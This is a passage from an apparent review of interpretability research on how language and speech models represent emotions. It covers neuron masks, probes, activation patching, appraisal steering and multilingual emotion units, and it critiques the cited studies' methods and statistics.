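| The masked neurons respond to | Accuracy on angry texts falls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
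| Emotion words | Only if the text contains one | The model less often mistakes neutral texts containing "furious" for angry ones |
| A topic, such as money | Only on texts about money | The model less often mistakes fearful or sad texts about money for angry ones |
| Unpleasantness | In every version | Accuracy also falls on fear and sadness, but not on joy |
| Intensity | Mainly when the anger is strong | Accuracy also falls on terror and ecstasy |
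| Emotional content in general | In every version | Accuracy falls on every emotion, and most wrong answers are "neutral" |
| Anger | In every version | Accuracy on other emotions hardly changes |

Real results will probably be mixed. If masking lowers accuracy on anger by 20 points for texts with emotion words and 5 points for texts without them, most of the effect seems to depend on the words. But the model may have recognised anger in fewer of the texts without emotion words before masking, which would leave less room for a fall. Comparing changes in the gap between the score for "anger" and the highest score for any other answer would reduce this problem.

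### Valence and intensity

Crossing cannot separate anger from unpleasantness, because there is no pleasant anger. Anger can only be compared with other unpleasant emotions to look for the shared pattern described earlier. Even this comparison is missing for happiness, the only clearly pleasant category in the speech and face experiments, so a "happiness mask" may be a mask for pleasantness in general. ConAct would even tend to select pleasantness neurons, since no other pleasant emotion in the set would also activate them. Adding pride, relief and gratitude to the test would show whether the mask lowers performance on them too.

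Intensity is easier to vary, because most emotions have mild and strong forms. Arousal, the scale from calm to excited, is a related property. Sun and colleagues found that a model's emotion directions separate joy and gratitude from sadness and grief along the pleasantness axis, and excitement and anger from relief and sadness along the arousal axis. They fitted these axes to the model's own ratings of 27 emotion words, so the method may account for part of this arrangement. Even so, the result suggests that an anger mask needs comparison with both unpleasant, calm emotions and pleasant, excited ones.

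Some emotions in speech are easy to confuse in this way. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that one speech model's steering directions for anger, happiness and surprise are very similar. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, told the three emotions apart with 68% accuracy in layer 24, where guessing would give 33%. The steering directions may mostly capture the energetic voice these emotions share.

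### Recognising emotion without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested how much six models depend on emotion words. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set of 80 texts contained emotion words, with ten texts for each of eight emotions, such as rage, grief and ecstasy. The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a collection of people's descriptions of events that made them feel a given emotion.

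Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the other set. It has 96 short scenes without emotion words (four for each combination of eight emotions and three topics) and 96 neutral texts on the same topics. In one grief scene, a woman sits at a table laid for two, opposite a photograph and a small urn.

Keeman trained probes on the residual stream and scored them by AUROC (called AUC in the section on answer bias), the share of pairs ordered correctly. Probes that separated emotional scenes from neutral ones reached 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models, within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Probes that identified the emotion scored at least 0.999 on texts with emotion words and between 0.933 and 0.989 on the scenes without them. Scores on these scenes were 1 to 2 points lower in the larger models and 5 to 7 points lower in the smallest.

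These losses in AUROC correspond to larger losses in accuracy. If the scores for the eight emotions are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to choosing the right emotion about 99% of the time, and 0.933 to about 74%. The missing emotion words may not explain the whole loss, because the two sets also have different authors and the scenes average 116 words. Adding an emotion word to the same scenes would isolate its effect.

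Keeman goes too far in arguing that all earlier studies used texts that signal emotion with explicit emotion words. Wang and colleagues kept such words out of their event descriptions, and crowd-enVENT contains sentences without them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) quotes one labelled as fear: "A housemate came at me with a knife".

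The emotional scenes might also be more vivid than the neutral texts. To check, Keeman wrote 24 detailed descriptions of things like watchmaking and cave formations, and ran the probe for the smaller instruction-tuned Llama on them. The probe gave these descriptions an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes, so vividness is an unlikely explanation. But nothing is at stake for anyone in the descriptions, so the probe may respond to people in trouble rather than to emotion itself.

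The evidence on topic is much weaker. Keeman tested whether scenes about the same emotion but different topics resembled one another more than scenes about different emotions. None of the 48 tests, one for each model and emotion, was significant after correction for multiple testing. Keeman estimates that, with so few scenes, each test had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. Each emotion may also not have been paired with every topic, since the topics for grief were bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, which are unlikely to suit ecstasy.

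### What removing and copying activations adds

Probes can show that a model has information without showing that the model uses it. Keeman therefore also set the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time to zero and measured how well the model still named the emotion. This is much less selective than a mask, since zeroing one feed-forward block in the 1B model removes 8,192 neurons.

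In the instruction-tuned 1B model, zeroing the attention block in layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the scenes without them. Keeman found that removing a single attention block lowered accuracy by more than 20% for one of the 16 blocks on texts with emotion words and for 12 on the scenes. For feed-forward blocks, the numbers were four and 14. No single block had this large an effect in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Replacing outputs with noise instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with higher counts.

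Keeman concludes that emotion words give a small model a shortcut, and that without them it has to combine information across nearly all its layers. A simpler explanation is that the scenes are harder, so damage disrupts performance on them more easily, as it did for fear in the earlier matrix. Keeman did not test the damaged models on a task without emotion, so general damage could also account for much of the loss. The experiments tested only whether the models could name the emotion, so they don't show which blocks the models need to detect that a text is emotional.

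In a second experiment, Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the scenes. This succeeded in seven of eight pairs with the same emotion and in all 17 pairs with different emotions. According to Keeman, the copied activations carried a general signal that something emotional was happening rather than a particular emotion, and this signal helped the model recognise the scene's own emotion.

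But the paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, copying activations from a rage text into a grief scene shifted the model's answer towards "rage", so the activations carried a particular emotion. For pairs with the same emotion, the two interpretations predict the same answer. The patching results are therefore poor evidence that detecting emotion and identifying it are separate processes, and the main evidence for that separation comes from the probes.

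### A mask that affects every emotion

If models do process "emotional or not" and "which emotion" separately, a generic matrix has an additional explanation. A mask on the first process should make the model miss anger, fear and joy alike. In this invented example, the changes are in percentage points, and the last column is a question about the topic of the same texts:

| Mask | Angry texts | Fearful texts | Joyful texts | Neutral texts | Topic question |
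|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Detection of emotion | −15 | −15 | −15 | +2 | 0 |
| Identification of anger | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two masks look identical in a matrix that covers only the three emotions. The experimenter can tell them apart by using neutral texts and the topic question, and by looking at which wrong answers the model gives. A model that no longer detects emotion should mostly answer "neutral". A mask that only made the model prefer "neutral" would produce the same row, so the experimenter also needs to check that the sensitivity $d'$ for emotional versus neutral texts has fallen.

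The usual selectors would probably miss a detection mask or mislabel it. For example, a neuron might fire on half of the tokens in angry, fearful, sad and joyful texts and on none in neutral texts. ConAct gives this neuron a margin of zero. Its average firing probability over the five categories is 0.4, so its MAD score is |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.1 for each emotion but |0 − 0.4| = 0.4 for "neutral". MAD would therefore put it in the neutral mask, which would reduce accuracy on everything except neutral texts. To look for detection neurons directly, an experimenter would compare emotional texts with their matched neutral versions.

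Keido Labs, Keeman's laboratory, lists an ongoing study that places detection and identification in perpendicular directions of the residual stream. Even if this holds up, the two processes could still use the same neurons. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but each depends on both coordinates. No independent group appears to have replicated the original study.

### A larger set of matched texts

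*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 texts for experiments of this kind. They include 192 scenes without emotion words, four for each combination of eight emotions and six topics, and a matched neutral text for each scene. In one rage scene, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the same father looks through the same kind of papers and finds that the fund has grown by four percent.

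The remaining texts are 48 milder emotional scenes and 48 vivid descriptions without emotion. The milder scenes allow a test of the intensity explanation, but only for three topics and without neutral counterparts. Keeman uses six topics because, with three or fewer, it is hard to tell a feature that responds to a topic from one that responds to an emotion.

Keeman ran a separate emotion classifier on the scenes to check for telltale vocabulary. It identified the correct emotion for only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% for texts with emotion words. It still rated the scenes as more emotional than their neutral versions, with average probabilities of 0.44 and 0.24 respectively. The scenes therefore lack the most obvious clues but still contain other telling words, such as "death" and "died" in those about medical failures, and a mask could affect the response to these words.

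The low score also leaves unclear how well the scenes convey the intended emotions. Keeman wrote all of them and has not had other people label them. If an anger mask had no effect on the rage scenes, that might be because the model did not represent them as rage.

The set is also small for testing a single mask. It has 24 scenes per emotion, so if a mask changed a fifth of the answers, the standard error would be almost 9 points, and a 14-point fall on rage would not be statistically significant. Averaging over all eight emotions reduces the standard error to about 3 points. Keeman had earlier estimated that the topic tests need 12 scenes per emotion and topic, but the new set still has four.

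### Appraisals instead of emotions

Anger may not have neurons of its own even when a model recognises it well. In appraisal theory, emotions depend on how a person judges a situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who is responsible for it. People tend to feel angry about an unpleasant event if they blame someone else and guilty if they blame themselves. A model might combine a few such judgements instead of detecting each emotion separately.

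Tak and colleagues tested this idea with the crowd-enVENT texts, whose writers had also rated their events on appraisals. For each appraisal $a$, they fitted a direction $v_a$ that predicts the ratings from the model's activations. They removed the part that overlaps with the directions for the other appraisals and added the rest to the residual stream with strength β:

$$z_a = (I - P_{-a})\,v_a, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a \rVert}$$

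Here $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $P_{-a}$ keeps only the part that combinations of the other appraisals' directions can produce.

They applied this in layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. Increasing "someone else is responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it made "guilt" more common. Increasing pleasantness led to more "joy" and "pride". Increasing pleasantness while reducing the other person's responsibility made "pride" more common, and "joy" disappeared. These results fit appraisal theory. The effects made less sense in early layers and were weak in late ones.

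Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals may only accompany emotions in the model without causing them. A more specific problem is that their method removes an appraisal direction's overlap with other appraisals but not with emotions. Suppose the direction for someone else's responsibility has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction for anger. Adding 10 units of the first then also adds 3 units of the second, which might make the answer "anger" more likely without changing how the model assigns responsibility. Asking the steered model who caused the event would test this.

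They also included a control that most emotion-mask studies lack, in which the model had to name the first word of a text instead of an emotion, in a prompt of the same form. Copying attention outputs between texts transferred the emotion best in the middle layers, whereas the last layers mattered most for the first word. The middle layers therefore don't simply handle the format of the task. However, naming a first word is much simpler than judging a situation, so the middle layers may still be important for understanding events in general.

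If the appraisal account is right, a successful "anger mask" may contain neurons for blame. The masked model should then mislabel anger as guilt or sadness more often than as joy. It should also do worse at identifying who caused a delay in an emotionally neutral text. Existing confusion matrices cannot show whether the model labels anger as guilt, the most telling error, because the six basic emotions do not include guilt. Appraisals might also partly explain why Lee and colleagues found that anger and disgust share so many neurons, since someone else is often to blame in both.

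### Masks for fourteen attributes

Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, built masks for attributes of emotions rather than for the emotions themselves. "Language-specific" in the title means learned from language alone, not limited to one language. They used RoBERTa, an older model with 36,864 neurons, and Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, the model gave a yes/no answer on whether a comment expressed it. Instead of a written question, the model received strings of numbers that the researchers had optimised for that emotion without changing the model's weights.

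People rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: pleasantness, arousal, similarity to six facial expressions, and six appraisals, including fairness and control. Li and colleagues then looked for neurons whose activations differed most between emotions that people rated differently. A pleasantness neuron, for example, should respond similarly to the prompts for joy and gratitude but differently to those for joy and grief. For each attribute, they zeroed between 1,500 and 6,000 of the best-matching neurons, or 4 to 16% of the total, and compared the results with those from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

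Masks for 12 of the 14 attributes lowered accuracy significantly more than random masks did, at least at some sizes. The exceptions were how much an emotion concerns oneself and how similar it is to a disgusted face. These two are useful controls because they show that the method used to select neurons doesn't always find ones that are harmful to remove. Attributes that mattered more in people's judgments of how similar two emotions are tended to matter more in the model too, with an average correlation of 0.47.

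Li and colleagues found no significant differences in how the masks affected the 27 emotions, and suggest that a single mechanism infers them all. This would contradict the idea that each emotion has separate neurons, but their test was poorly suited to the question. They used Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether the 27 drops in accuracy form more than one cluster. Drops spread evenly from 0 to 20 points would count as a single cluster, even though accuracy would have fallen far more for some emotions than for others.

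The test was also insensitive. The lowest p-value in 98 tests was 0.127, although around 12 should fall below that level if p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers' data already allow a better test, using a matrix with 14 attributes as rows and 27 emotions as columns. If the fairness neurons represent judgements about fairness, masking them should do the most damage to the emotions for which fairness matters most.

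Li and colleagues selected neurons by their activations on the optimised prompts without any comments, so the words and topics of particular comments could not directly influence the choice. But the masked neurons may mainly encode the instruction. If so, masking would remove information about which emotion to detect, even if the model processed the comment as well as before. Zeroing the neurons only while the model processes the comment would help distinguish this effect from impaired processing of the comment.

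### Emotion units across four languages

Another way to rule out particular words is to change the language. A unit that responds only to the English word "furious" should not respond to an angry sentence in Japanese. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) trained the multilingual model XLM-R to classify emotions in English texts, then examined its activations on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian texts. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model.

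About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units were active for the same emotion in all four languages, and about 35% in only one. The rest responded weakly. Shared units were especially common for fear and joy and less common for love. Arabic had 111 units of its own and Japanese had 98, but Slovenian had only 13, which the researchers attribute to its greater similarity to English.

These percentages depend on a cut-off of 0.5 for counting a unit as active. A unit with an average activation of 0.51 in Arabic and 0.49 in the other languages would count as specific to Arabic. The model was also not very good at the task, scoring between 0.35 and 0.44 out of 1 on macro-F1, which combines precision and hit rate. Some units may therefore reflect the model's mistakes rather than a shared understanding of emotion.

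Singh and colleagues did not ablate any units, so their results are correlational. The multilingual speech experiments provide causal evidence, since masks selected in one language often worked in others, but those masks may depend on tone of voice, which languages can share even when the words differ. Masking the shared anger units in XLM-R would extend the test to text. If these units carry anger, accuracy on anger should fall in all four languages. Accuracy on fear would also have to stay the same, since otherwise the units might carry unpleasantness or intensity, which languages can share just as easily.
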